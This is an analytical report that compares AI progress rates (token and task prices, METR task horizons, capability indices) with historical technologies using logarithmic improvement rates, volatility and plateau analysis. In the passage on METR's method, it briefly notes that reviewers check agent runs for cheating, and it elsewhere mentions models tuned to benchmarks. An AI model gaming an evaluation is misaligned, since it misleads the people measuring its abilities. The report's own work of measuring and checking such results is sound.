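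Profit margins can change quickly. Between 1 August and early September 2026, OpenAI's effective token price fell 38 percent and Anthropic's 22 percent, according to Fortune (2026), which also describes a price war among Chinese developers. Better chips can't explain much of a fall that large in under six weeks. Margins matter less over longer periods. If sellers went from charging twice their costs to charging half their costs, the price would fall fourfold. That would add 2.4 to k if measured over seven months, but 0.28 if measured over five years.

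Nils Lehr, an economist who commented on Roodman and Bye's article, pointed out that investors have let AI companies sell at a loss, which was less true of the other technologies compared. As with profit margins on chips, a constant percentage subsidy doesn't change k. A growing subsidy would exaggerate the rate, but it would have to grow enormously to explain most of a 13-fold annual fall in price over several years.

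A larger part of the fall comes from developers learning to fit a given capability into smaller models, which cost less to run. One way to do this is distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that distillation is the main reason for the threefold fall that remains after adjusting for hardware and competition. As the largest models improve, the small models trained on them also improve and reach scores that used to require a large model. Epoch AI found that the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier.

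Developers can also make a model cheaper to run by training a small one for much longer than would be efficient if training were the only cost. Tadepalli cites an estimate that a developer can make a model ten times cheaper to run by using 10 to 100 times as much compute to train it. This makes sense for a model with millions of users, but the price of an answer then falls faster than the total cost of providing it, unless the developer recovers the extra training cost through the price. Companies that host open-weight models don't have to recover that cost, because somebody else paid for the training.

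Better serving software has helped too, for example by storing a model's numbers in fewer bits or having a small model draft text for a larger one to check. As described earlier, the capacity to run AI agents grew about 1.8 times as much as peak computing power in the year to November 2026. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a good reason to doubt that such savings can continue for long on any one type of chip. A chip can't be busy more than 100 percent of the time, and a number can't take up less than one bit.

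The threefold remainder and the threefold gain in training efficiency may not measure the same progress, although Tadepalli treats them as agreeing. If distillation explains most of the remainder, the match is partly a coincidence, because distillation depends on someone having already paid to train a larger model.

### Price per token and price per task

The price of a task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens the task takes. In logarithmic terms,

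k per task = k per token − growth rate of tokens per task

Reasoning models use more tokens per answer because they write out long chains of intermediate steps first. Suppose a model answers a question in 1,000 tokens at $10 per million, or one cent. A year later, a reasoning model costs $2 per million tokens but uses 10,000 of them to answer the same question, so its answer costs two cents. The price per token has fallen fivefold (k = 1.61), but the price per answer has doubled (k = −0.69).

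The customer in this example may also be getting a better answer. If the old answer was good enough and the old model is still on sale, the price of that capability remains one cent. The lowest price of a fixed score therefore rises only when a provider raises its price or withdraws a model. Gundlach and colleagues found some increases, usually because cheap hosts had dropped an old model.

Using the best model available has clearly become more expensive. The cost of running the record-holding model on the three benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 on a set of reasoning puzzles called ARC-AGI. Part of the progress in benchmark scores therefore comes from spending more to run models, just as part comes from scaling up training. For models at the price frontier, holding cost constant roughly halves the yearly improvement on GPQA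 Diamond but makes much less difference on the other two benchmarks.

Newer models can also reach the same score with fewer tokens. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), a summary of work by Epoch AI, describes a mathematics test on which o4-mini used 43 million tokens in April 2025 to get about 27 percent right. That December, GPT-5.2 got the same score with 5 million. Even if each GPT-5.2 token cost three times as much, running the test would cost 65 percent less.

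Two analyses from 2026 differ on whether the price of a completed task has fallen. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, from August, uses measured costs per task and finds that a given level of capability costs about a thirtieth of what it did a year earlier (k = 3.40). *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds no established fall, because the extra tokens used by reasoning models offset the lower token prices.

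The estimates most likely differ because they track prices for different buyers. CatalystNeuro, like Roodman and Bye, looks for the cheapest model that is good enough. Zhu estimates how prices changed across a whole market of 3,208 models and 86 providers, including many that a buyer looking for the lowest price would not choose.

The rate of improvement calculated from Zhu's token prices also depends heavily on the adjustment for quality. Following each model from month to month, as statistical agencies do for software, gives k = 0.07 (growth factor 1.07), but misses the savings when a customer switches to a newer model. A regression that holds benchmark performance constant gives k = 0.51 (growth factor 1.67). Both figures come from a November 2026 revision, and the August version had 0.10 and 0.73. In the August version, leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training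 data barely changed the ranking of the models, but it changed the quality-adjusted rate by 0.49 a year. The price index depends on the distances between models, which can be wrong even when the ranking is right.

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) groups models by market tier instead. Token prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models (k = 0.63, growth factor 1.88) and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones (k = 0.45, growth factor 1.56). These rates understate improvement because an economy model in 2026 is far more capable than one from 2023. The Santa Fe rates for television sets understate improvement for the same reason, since they don't account for better sets.

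### The price of light and the price of a DNA base

Nordhaus met the same problem in an earlier study of the history of lighting. People buy candles, kerosene, bulbs and electricity to get light, so he calculated the price of a lumen-hour, a fixed quantity of light, from each source. The real price of light fell more than 3,000-fold between 1800 and 1992, which corresponds to a k of about 0.04 (growth factor 1.04). Ordinary price indexes missed most of this fall because they tracked the price of each fuel or lamp and captured little of the drop in the price of light when households switched from one to another.

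Zhu's lower figure has the same flaw as those indexes. Pricing a benchmark score is an attempt to do for AI what Nordhaus did for light, but a score is a less reliable unit than a lumen-hour. A lumen-hour is the same amount of light whether it comes from a candle or a fluorescent tube, while two models with the same score can differ in speed, reliability and abilities that the benchmark doesn't test. Developers can also tune a model to a benchmark, deliberately or by accident, and Epoch AI thinks this has become more common since 2024.

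DNA sequencing is the closest match to AI among technologies whose prices have fallen steeply. As with AI, customers buy a service, in this case the reading of DNA bases, and successive machines have provided it by quite different methods. The latest data point in synthesis.cc's *DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Costs and Productivity for 2025* (2025) is based on an instrument that can sequence more than 30,000 human genomes a year and needs about an hour of human work to start each run.

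Roodman and Bye write that AI is getting cheaper four times faster than DNA sequencing did. The ratio makes sense only if it compares logarithmic rates, which puts sequencing at about k = 0.64 (growth factor 1.9). Their other comparisons imply about 0.43 for computing power (1.5), 0.14 for lithium batteries (1.15) and 0.05 for electricity in the century to 1973 (1.05). Farmer and Lafond's rate for sequencing is higher, at 0.84, because the result depends heavily on the years covered. AI's price still falls about three times as fast as that.

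### Which price series could enter a cost dataset

A fair entry has to price the same service throughout and include everything the buyer pays for it. Du's tiers don't price the same service throughout. Token prices leave out how many tokens a model uses, and so part of what the buyer pays, although this mattered less in 2025 than it might seem. Epoch AI excluded reasoning models, and when it checked six of its trends against the full cost of running a benchmark, the two rates that differed most were 200-fold and 400-fold a year. The threefold remainder in *The Price of Progress* helps explain prices but doesn't measure what customers pay.

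| Series | k | Growth factor | Suitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest cost per question, Roodman and Bye | 2.57 | 13 | Good, as a series of record low prices |
| Cheapest cost of a benchmark, Gundlach and colleagues | 1.67–2.46 | 5.3–11.7 | Good, but covers only 19 months |
| The same capability two years after it was new, Roodman and Bye | 1.55 | 4.7 | Good for comparison with established products |
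| Quality-adjusted market prices, Zhu | 0.51 | 1.67 | Closest to the Santa Fe method, but per token |
| GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, Epoch AI | 3.7 | 40 | Poor, one threshold over 21 months |

Roodman and Bye's average of 2.57 is the best single entry, provided it is labeled as tracking the lowest price on offer. Many of the Santa Fe series, such as those for beer and cars, begin long after the product was new, so 1.55 is the fairer figure to compare with them.

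None of these series would meet Nagy and colleagues' ten-year requirement. The oldest price in the AI data, GPT-3's, dates from November 2021. The shortest series that Farmer and Lafond accepted, for sorbitol, covers eight years, and AI prices can't match that length until 2028 at the earliest.

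## The length of tasks that AI agents can complete

AI agents are language models that use tools, such as a code editor, to do a job in many steps. The length of the software tasks that the best agents complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every seven months since 2019 (k = 1.29, growth factor 3.6), and recently about every 3.6 months (k = 2.31, growth factor 10). Both rates are higher than any in the MIT or Santa Fe data. But they are harder to rank than the rates for AI prices, because task length is only one way to measure difficulty, and another measure would give a different k.

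### How METR measures a task horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the measure in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) used 170 tasks, including 66 short pieces of software work, a varied set of programming, machine learning and cybersecurity problems, and a few research projects meant to take an expert about eight hours each.

METR first pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do the tasks, and times them. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. The professionals know nothing about the project beforehand, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer, who would need more time than someone who already knew the project.

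Each agent then attempts every task six times, and METR's reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which can take the form

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the probability of success, t is the length of the task, h is the agent's horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. An agent with a horizon of one hour and β = 1 would complete 80 percent of 15-minute tasks and 20 percent of four-hour tasks. The last step is a regression of ln h on the models' release dates, whose slope is k.

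A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Doing many short jobs doesn't give an agent a long horizon, because METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

### Growth since 2019

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 update, enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and estimated new horizons for 14 models.

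| Tasks and period | Doubling time | k | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged suite, with older estimates for models before 2023 | 196 days | 1.29 | 3.6 |
| Original suite, since 2023 | 165 days | 1.53 | 4.6 |
| Enlarged suite, since 2023 | 131 days | 1.94 | 6.9 |
| Original suite, since 2024 | 109 days | 2.32 | 10 |
| Enlarged suite, since 2024 | 89 days | 2.86 | 17 |
| Suite of November 2026 | 3.6 months | 2.31 | 10 |

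The rate since 2023 rose from 1.53 to 1.94 in the update, even though most of the models were the same. METR attributes the changes in its estimates mainly to the revised set of tasks and random variation between runs, and less to new testing software. On the larger set of tasks, the horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35 and 57 percent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 percent. METR thinks the added tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The rate therefore depends on the tasks used as well as the period measured.

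METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a second-hand report, gives the 3.6-month doubling time and puts the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about one working week. A rough check supports the doubling time. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes in late 2025, and reaching 40 hours within a year requires k of at least 2.0 (a growth factor of 7.5).

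This is also faster than an informed forecaster expected. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. The blog post *METR Time Horizons* forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, took up a sizable share of computing budgets. The latest doubling time is longer than 89 days, but the tasks have changed again, so this isn't good evidence of a slowdown.

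### Why the choice of scale changes k

The length of tasks that AI agents can complete is measured in hours, and ratios of hours are meaningful, so it has an improvement rate, k. But length matters only as a proxy for difficulty, and there is no reason to assume that a task twice as long is exactly twice as hard.

Suppose the difficulty D of a task rises as a power of its length T, so that D = T^γ. Then ln D = γ ln T, and the improvement rate for difficulty is γ times the rate for length.

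| γ | Four-hour task compared with a one-hour task | k since 2019 (growth factor) | Recent k (growth factor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.4 times as hard | 0.32 (1.4) | 0.58 (1.8) |
| 0.5 | Twice as hard | 0.64 (1.9) | 1.16 (3.2) |
| 1 | Four times as hard | 1.29 (3.6) | 2.31 (10) |
| 1.5 | Eight times as hard | 1.93 (6.9) | 3.47 (32) |

With γ = 0.5, AI's progress since 2019 is about as fast as that of optical telecommunication (0.651). With γ = 0.25, even AI's recent rate is below optical telecommunication's. If each doubling of length added only a fixed amount of difficulty, progress would be linear and have no constant k. All these scales put the models in the same order, so METR's data can't show which is right.

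The best argument for γ = 1 is that employers pay for labour by the hour, so an agent that can do a ten-hour task saves ten times as much as one that can do a one-hour task. However, ten separate one-hour tasks save just as much labour, and METR deliberately doesn't count those as a longer task. A longer horizon adds the ability to keep a single piece of work on course, which has no market price per hour.

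As tasks get longer, their difficulty may also rise faster for AI than for people. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of AI agents and human experts on machine learning research problems. The top agents scored about four times as high as the experts when both had two hours, but with 32 hours, the experts scored twice as high as the agents.

### Spending, reliability and agent software

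Task horizons don't account for cost. Epoch AI's estimates for the growth in training costs range from 2.4-fold to 3.5-fold a year (k = 0.88 to 1.25). Subtracting those rates reduces the long-run growth rate of horizons from 1.29 to between 0.04 and 0.41, and the recent rate from 2.31 to between 1.06 and 1.43. This correction is crude, because one training run produces a model that does millions of jobs. Still, it suggests that before the recent acceleration, horizons grew only modestly faster than training costs. Horizons would need a similar correction for the cost of running the agents.

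The choice of a 50 percent success rate affects k much less. Rearranging the logistic curve gives the horizon at any other probability p as h × ((1 − p)/p)^(1/β). With β = 1, the 80 percent horizon is a quarter of the 50 percent horizon. If β is the same for every model, a stricter standard divides every horizon by the same number and leaves k unchanged. METR finds similar trends at 50 and 80 percent. It doesn't report a 99 percent horizon, because that would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

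An agent's performance also depends on the software that gives the model its tools and manages its steps. When METR replaced its own system with one from the UK AI Security Institute, o3's horizon on the original tasks fell from 94 to 78 minutes, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Even the larger change equals less than three months of progress at the long-run rate.

### When models outgrow the test

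The enlarged suite has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but METR measured human times for only five of them, and the other times are estimates. The shortest tasks are too easy to tell strong models apart. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that a 98 percent success rate on the 82 tasks of up to four minutes gives almost no information about Claude Opus 4.6.

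METR estimated that model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the enlarged suite as nearly saturated, and METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Results near this limit also depend more on how the data are analysed. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting one statistical mistake lowered recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20 percent and affected earlier models less. Lowering only the last point of a two-year series by 20 percent would reduce k, calculated from the series' endpoints, by 0.11.

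Errors in the human times affect the growth rate less than they affect the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to account for failed human attempts and for tasks that few or no people had completed. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. If all the human times are twice as long as they should be, all the horizons are too, and the growth rate is the same.

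An error that grows with task length would change the slope. If METR had assigned more skilled people to the harder tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they are, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether this had happened. It would affect k in the same way as changing γ. For example, if true length rose as the 1.1 power of measured length, k would be 10 percent higher.

The human data matter far more when an agent's success rate is compared with that of humans instead of a fixed 50 percent. People fail at long tasks too, so the horizon can be defined as the task length at which an agent stops doing better than they do. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* uses this definition and estimates a horizon of more than 800,000 years for Claude Opus 4.5. That estimate falls to 36 minutes if better-motivated people could do about twice as well on the longest tasks. It is too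 unstable to be used as an improvement rate, but it shows how little can be learned from METR's data about human performance on long tasks.

### Whether the curve is levelling off

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue that a plateau fits METR's data about as well as continued exponential growth does. They fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises quickly and then levels off, to the horizons of 15 leading models. The curve's inflection point, after which growth slows, fell on 6 June 2025.

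Ge and colleagues' curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But they measured errors in minutes, so a 20 percent error at two hours counts much more than a 20 percent error at two minutes, and the newest models get most of the weight. METR fitted the logarithms of the task lengths instead. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two scores aren't directly comparable.

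Later models provide a better test. A sigmoid reaches half its maximum at its inflection point. The best models of mid-2025 had horizons of roughly 100 minutes in the data that Ge and colleagues used, so their curve should level off at around three and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.6 passed that within months, and even the low end of its interval is 5.3 hours, so this predicted plateau didn't happen.

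Ge and colleagues also propose a model that is harder to dismiss, which multiplies one sigmoid for the basic abilities of language models by another for reasoning. On their fit, basic abilities reached their inflection point in November 2024 and reasoning would reach its own in June 2026. Successive S-curves can look like one exponential as long as new ones keep starting, so continued growth would depend on another breakthrough. The reported 3.6-month doubling suggests that reasoning has not yet levelled off or that something else is now driving growth, but neither would guarantee another breakthrough after that. Ge and colleagues consider continued exponential growth plausible.

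METR objects that S-curve fits can't locate a plateau before growth has clearly slowed. The early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data produce very different estimates of the maximum.

### Office work and judgement

METR's tasks are mostly software work with answers that a computer can check. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Labor Department's catalogue of occupations. Workers with relevant experience gave more than 60,000 ratings to answers from 41 models. An answer counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits.

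On tasks of about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from 60 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025. The researchers express this improvement as two rates, one of which is about ten or more times the other.

| Standard for the answer | Task length doubles every | k (growth factor) | Failure rate halves every | k (growth factor) |
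|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally sufficient | 2.7 months | 3.08 (22) | 2.2–2.8 years | 0.25–0.32 (1.3–1.4) |
| Average worker's quality | 2.4 months | 3.47 (32) | 2.3–3.1 years | 0.22–0.30 (1.3) |
| Better than average worker | 1.6 months | 5.20 (181) | 3.2–4.5 years | 0.15–0.22 (1.2) |

The length of tasks that AI can complete is growing faster here than on METR's tests. AI improves about as fast as optical or magnetic storage did when measured by its failures, or more slowly under the strictest standard.

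Task length has so little effect on success in this study that a small improvement greatly lengthens the horizon. A tenfold increase in task length lowers the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), by only 0.27. If a new model raises the log-odds by 0.27, which takes a 60 percent success rate to about 66 percent, it can do tasks ten times as long at the old success rate. On METR's tasks, a tenfold increase in length lowers the log-odds by 1.08, so the same improvement would make the horizon only 1.8 times as long. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure speed by the change in success rates. They note that when the curve is almost flat, even a negligible improvement could produce an extremely short doubling time.

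The study is a limited test of agents because the models received all the information they needed in the prompt and had to answer in at most 700 words, without opening files or consulting anyone. Mertens and colleagues also kept only tasks on which they expected AI to save at least 10 percent of a worker's time.

Data from inside AI companies suggest slower progress on ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares companies' internal figures with horizons projected from benchmark scores. At 80 percent success, the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap wouldn't affect k, but Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the projections between June and October 2026. That finding covers only four months at one company, and employees may give agents harder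 work as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

Some work has no measurable horizon yet. The November update includes tasks that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models designed new tests for AI systems, but METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A task that no model completes can't contribute to a growth rate, so a suite of tasks that AI has begun to complete will tend to show faster progress than a random sample of work.

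### Capability indices

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index doesn't depend on a single suite, but it has no k because its zero point is arbitrary. Suppose the best score rises from 150 to 164 in a year, which is about the recent pace. Calculating k from these scores gives ln(164/150) = 0.09 (growth factor 1.09). If Epoch AI had chosen a zero point that made every score 100 points lower, the same models would score 50 and 64, and k would be 0.25 (growth factor 1.28).

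Temperature in degrees Celsius has the same problem, since 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10. But a Celsius degree is the same size everywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has even this property, so a gain of one point may be a large improvement in one part of the scale and trivial in another. If so, the index can rank models but can't show whether progress is speeding up.

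METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the interval as 1.3 to 3 times and describes the measure as progress on Epoch AI's index. A ratio between two slopes doesn't depend on where the scale's zero is, so "twice as fast" is more meaningful than a percentage gain in the score. But the ratio assumes that a point represents the same amount of progress at the top of the scale as lower down. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily check the result another way.

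A high score on the index also doesn't guarantee good results in real work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. The two models in the title have the highest scores on the index, but neither they nor the other four met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees.

### Time between failures and aircraft range

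Engineers rate machines by the mean time between failures, which resembles a task horizon. If an agent has the same small chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, its probability of completing a task of length t is p = exp(−λt), where λ is the failure rate. The 50 percent horizon is then 0.693/λ and the mean time between failures is 1/λ, so both have the same improvement rate, k, and doubling either one requires halving the failure rate.

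According to Margondai and colleagues, Ord found in 2025 that this model fits METR's data. They say it makes the 80 percent horizon roughly four times shorter than the 50 percent horizon, but the formula gives a factor of ln(0.5)/ln(0.8), or about 3.1.

Individual tasks don't follow the pattern as well as the averages do. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, close to its horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. With a constant failure rate and six attempts per task, it should have succeeded every time on at most 7 percent of them. Most of its failures were therefore due to particular tasks it couldn't do, whereas a machine that breaks down at random might well succeed on the next attempt. The comparison with machines also requires converting hours, because a pump's time between failures is measured in its own running time, while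 an agent's horizon is measured in the time a person would take to do the task.

Aircraft range is like the task horizon in other ways, since both measure the most that one machine can do without stopping and neither is divided by cost. The Wright brothers' longest flight on their first day, in December 1903, covered 852 feet. In June 1919, Alcock and Brown flew about 1,890 miles across the Atlantic. Those two distances give k = 0.60 (growth factor 1.8), which is close to the top of the MIT list. Aircraft have a rate of only 0.122 on that list, where they are measured by passenger-miles per hour. The first nonstop, unrefuelled flight around the world, in 1986, covered about 25,000 miles, so k between 1919 and 1986 was only 0.04 (growth factor 1.04).

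AI's time horizon also started near zero, with tasks that take people seconds, and a technology that starts that low can multiply its record many times in a few years. Growth in aircraft range slowed partly because few travellers need to fly farther than halfway around the world. Work has no such natural limit on length, so a similar slowdown in AI would have to come from the technology or its cost.

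## Short records and selective data

Half of the MIT series cover 35 years or more, while most AI series cover fewer than ten. A few unusual years can greatly change the rate measured from a short record, especially in a fast and erratic technology. If AI progress is as erratic as that of other fast technologies, a rate of 1.10 (growth factor 3) measured over six years can't be distinguished from the 0.84 (growth factor 2.32) measured for DNA sequencing over twelve.

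### Progress as a random walk

Fitting a straight line to the logarithm of performance treats each departure from the trend as temporary, so a bad year has no effect on later ones. Farmer and Lafond use a random walk with drift instead, in which each year starts from wherever the last one ended. For performance per dollar, the model is

ln Q(t) = ln Q(t − 1) + k + n(t)

where n(t) is a random shock that averages zero. The standard deviation of the shocks, σ, is the technology's volatility. Shocks accumulate, so if a price ends one year 20 percent above its expected level, the forecast for every later year is also 20 percent higher.

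An estimate of k from m yearly changes is the average of those changes, so it includes the average of m shocks. Its standard error, the typical size of the resulting mistake, is σ/√m. Halving the error takes a record four times as long. Measuring more often over the same period doesn't help. Three years of quarterly prices contain more shocks than three years of annual prices, but each shock is smaller. An AI series with dozens of models can therefore give only an imprecise estimate of k if the models all came out within three years.

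A forecast τ years ahead goes wrong because of future shocks and because the estimate of k is slightly off. Adding the two variances gives

variance of forecast error = σ²(τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks. The second comes from the error in k, whose effect on the forecast grows in proportion to the horizon. The two terms are equal when the horizon is as long as the record.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, each based on only six years of data. The errors grew with the forecast horizon as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the simple model implied. Shocks in neighbouring years tend to go in the same direction, and a version of the model that allows for this matched the errors well. Forecasts also improved as the researchers used more past data, up to the maximum they tested of 16 yearly changes, which suggests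 that a technology's longest available record is usually the best guide to its rate.

Even a long record leaves a lot of uncertainty. Solar modules had become cheaper at about 0.10 a year (growth factor 1.11) over 33 yearly changes. But Farmer and Lafond still estimated about a 5 percent chance that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

### Two fast technologies compared

The Santa Fe series for DNA sequencing has 13 yearly costs, which give 12 changes with a volatility of 0.83. The standard error of the estimated rate, 0.84, is therefore 0.83/√12, or 0.24. Two standard errors on either side of the rate give a range from 0.36 to 1.32 (growth factors of 1.4 to 3.7).

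For an AI series with k = 1.10 and six yearly changes, σ has to be estimated from other technologies. Farmer and Lafond's fitted line, σ = 0.02 + 0.76k, gives σ = 0.86, so the standard error of k is 0.86/√6, or 0.35. The range within two standard errors of k is 0.40 to 1.80, which corresponds to yearly growth factors of 1.5 to 6.0.

The two rates differ by 0.26, and the standard error of the difference is √(0.24² + 0.35²), or 0.42. A gap this small could easily arise by chance even if both technologies had the same underlying rate. More years of AI data wouldn't settle the question, because the standard error for DNA sequencing alone is nearly as large as the gap. Allowing for good years that cluster together raises the two standard errors to about 0.32 and 0.46.

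Forecasts from such a short record have very wide error ranges. The central forecast for the AI series three years ahead is a 27-fold gain, with a one-standard-error range of about 4-fold to 170-fold.

The same calculation gives rough standard errors for the main AI series.

| Series | k | Growth factor | Years | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips, performance per dollar | 0.40 | 1.49 | 3 | 0.19 |
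| Language-model training efficiency, Epoch AI's 2024 study | 0.99 | 2.7 | 11 | 0.23 |
| Task horizons since 2019 | 1.29 | 3.6 | 7 | 0.38 |
| Price of a fixed capability | 2.57 | 13 | 3 | 1.14 |

These errors cover only the luck of the years. They leave out doubts about the measurements themselves, which for training efficiency are probably larger.

### Whether AI is equally volatile

All of these AI figures are based on the assumption that AI follows the same link between speed and volatility as the Santa Fe technologies. That link is well established for slow technologies, but above k = 0.12 the line depends on only five technologies, none faster than k = 0.84. Farmer and Lafond also fitted a curve, σ = 0.51 × k^0.72, in which volatility rises more slowly. Using this curve reduces the standard error of the six-year AI series from 0.35 to 0.22, which still isn't enough to separate AI from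 DNA sequencing. The choice between line and curve matters more for the price of a fixed capability, where the curve reduces the error from 1.14 to 0.58.

The performance per dollar of AI chips rose at a rate of 0.21 from 2023 to 2024 and 0.65 from 2024 to 2025. The standard deviation of these changes is 0.31, close to the 0.32 that the line predicts. Two changes are too few to confirm a pattern, but they give no reason to think AI hardware improves unusually steadily. The price of matching GPT-4's science score also fell erratically, with two thirds of the drop in eleven weeks.

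Task horizons may differ, because much of the scatter in METR's data comes from the choice of tasks and from random variation between runs. These errors affect one model's score but don't carry over to the next, so a fitted line averages them out much faster than it would lasting shocks. If most of the noise comes from testing, the random-walk error of 0.38 is probably too large.

Published intervals can be far too narrow when shocks last. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for chips, 0.31 to 0.51, implies a standard error of about 0.06, a third of the random-walk figure. The interval reflects the uncertainty in fitting a line to those three years of data, but not the possibility that three other years could have produced a different line.

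### How the choice of years changes the rate

Genome sequencing improved at a rate of 0.293 (growth factor 1.34) in Triulzi and Magee's data, which run from 1970 to 2004, and at 0.84 in the Santa Fe series, which runs from 2001 to 2013. The measures are nearly the same (base pairs per dollar in one and the cost of a human-sized genome in the other), so most of the difference comes from the periods covered. The two rates are about 2.2 standard errors apart, or 1.7 if good years cluster. Improvement in sequencing probably did accelerate, though luck may account for part of the gap.

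Nordhaus's data on computing show the same effect, with k = 0.19 (growth factor 1.21) from 1850 to 2006 but k = 0.743 (growth factor 2.10) in the fastest decade. Comparing AI's last few years with another technology's average over a century therefore favours AI.

A fair test would compare periods of equal length. For a six-year AI series, a researcher would calculate k for every six-year period in every older record, keep the fastest period from each technology, and see where AI ranks among them. Keeping only the fastest is strict, but researchers tend to start measuring a technology when it is already improving quickly, so the years in the AI series are hardly a random sample. A less strict test would compare AI with all the periods.

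Random variation alone makes this test much harder to pass than a comparison of averages. If the 12 changes for DNA sequencing are split into halves of six, with a volatility of 0.83, the faster half would be expected to have a k of about 1.03 (growth factor 2.8) even if the underlying rate never changed. That is nearly as high as the AI series' k of 1.10.

Some technologies have improved even faster. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) reports that lasers raised the record intensity of artificial light by ten orders of magnitude in the 16 years to 1976. This rate, k = 1.44 (growth factor 4.2), is faster than the long-run growth of task horizons and lasted more than twice as long. Neither measure is divided by cost, so the two are reasonably comparable. However, the MIT researchers would probably have treated the laser as the start of a new domain,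 and some of the gain may come from the initial jump over older light sources.

### Plateaus

The record for light intensity did not rise for 19 years after 1976. AI Impacts looked for such pauses in 11 long series, including bridge spans, land speed and the efficiency of steam power plants. It found 23 periods of progress, which lasted 20 years on average, and 18 plateaus, which averaged 21 years. The land speed record stalled three times between 1909 and 1997.

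Together, the series spent about 45 percent of this time on plateaus, so their average rate over the whole period was a little over half their rate while they were improving. If an AI series has so far covered only a period of progress, its rate would need to be lowered by a similar proportion before being compared with the full record of an older technology. This would lower k = 1.10 to about 0.60 (growth factor 1.8), slightly below optical telecommunication.

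That discount is crude because AI Impacts identified the plateaus by eye and took many of its series from an investigation of sudden jumps in technology, which may have favoured technologies that improved unevenly. Most of the MIT and Santa Fe records are also too short to contain a full cycle of progress and stagnation. For example, the bandwidth and distance of fibre-optic cables did not improve from 1985 to 1990, but the MIT series for optical telecommunication starts in 1988 and misses most of the pause.

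Plateaus have several possible causes. Some technologies approach a physical limit, while others reach the limits of a basic design and improve little until a new one is found. Falling fuel prices can remove the reason to build more efficient tractors, and the Second World War moved researchers to other work. A long run of fast progress therefore doesn't show that a technology won't plateau. In Farmer and Lafond's tests, technologies tended to improve slightly less than forecast at the longest horizons, although the shortfall wasn't statistically significant for forecasts of up to 11 years.

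### Selection in the datasets and in AI

Researchers can calculate rates only for technologies that somebody kept measuring. Products that failed early rarely leave a 20-year price series, and Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies whose costs had not clearly fallen. Leaving out failures makes the typical technology look faster and lowers AI's percentile, but it doesn't change AI's rank. AI chips, at 0.40, are behind four technologies whether the Santa Fe list has 53 entries or 66.

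Leaving out fast technologies matters more at the top of the ranking. If software has improved as quickly as the patent-based predictions suggest, including it would move AI down from first place.

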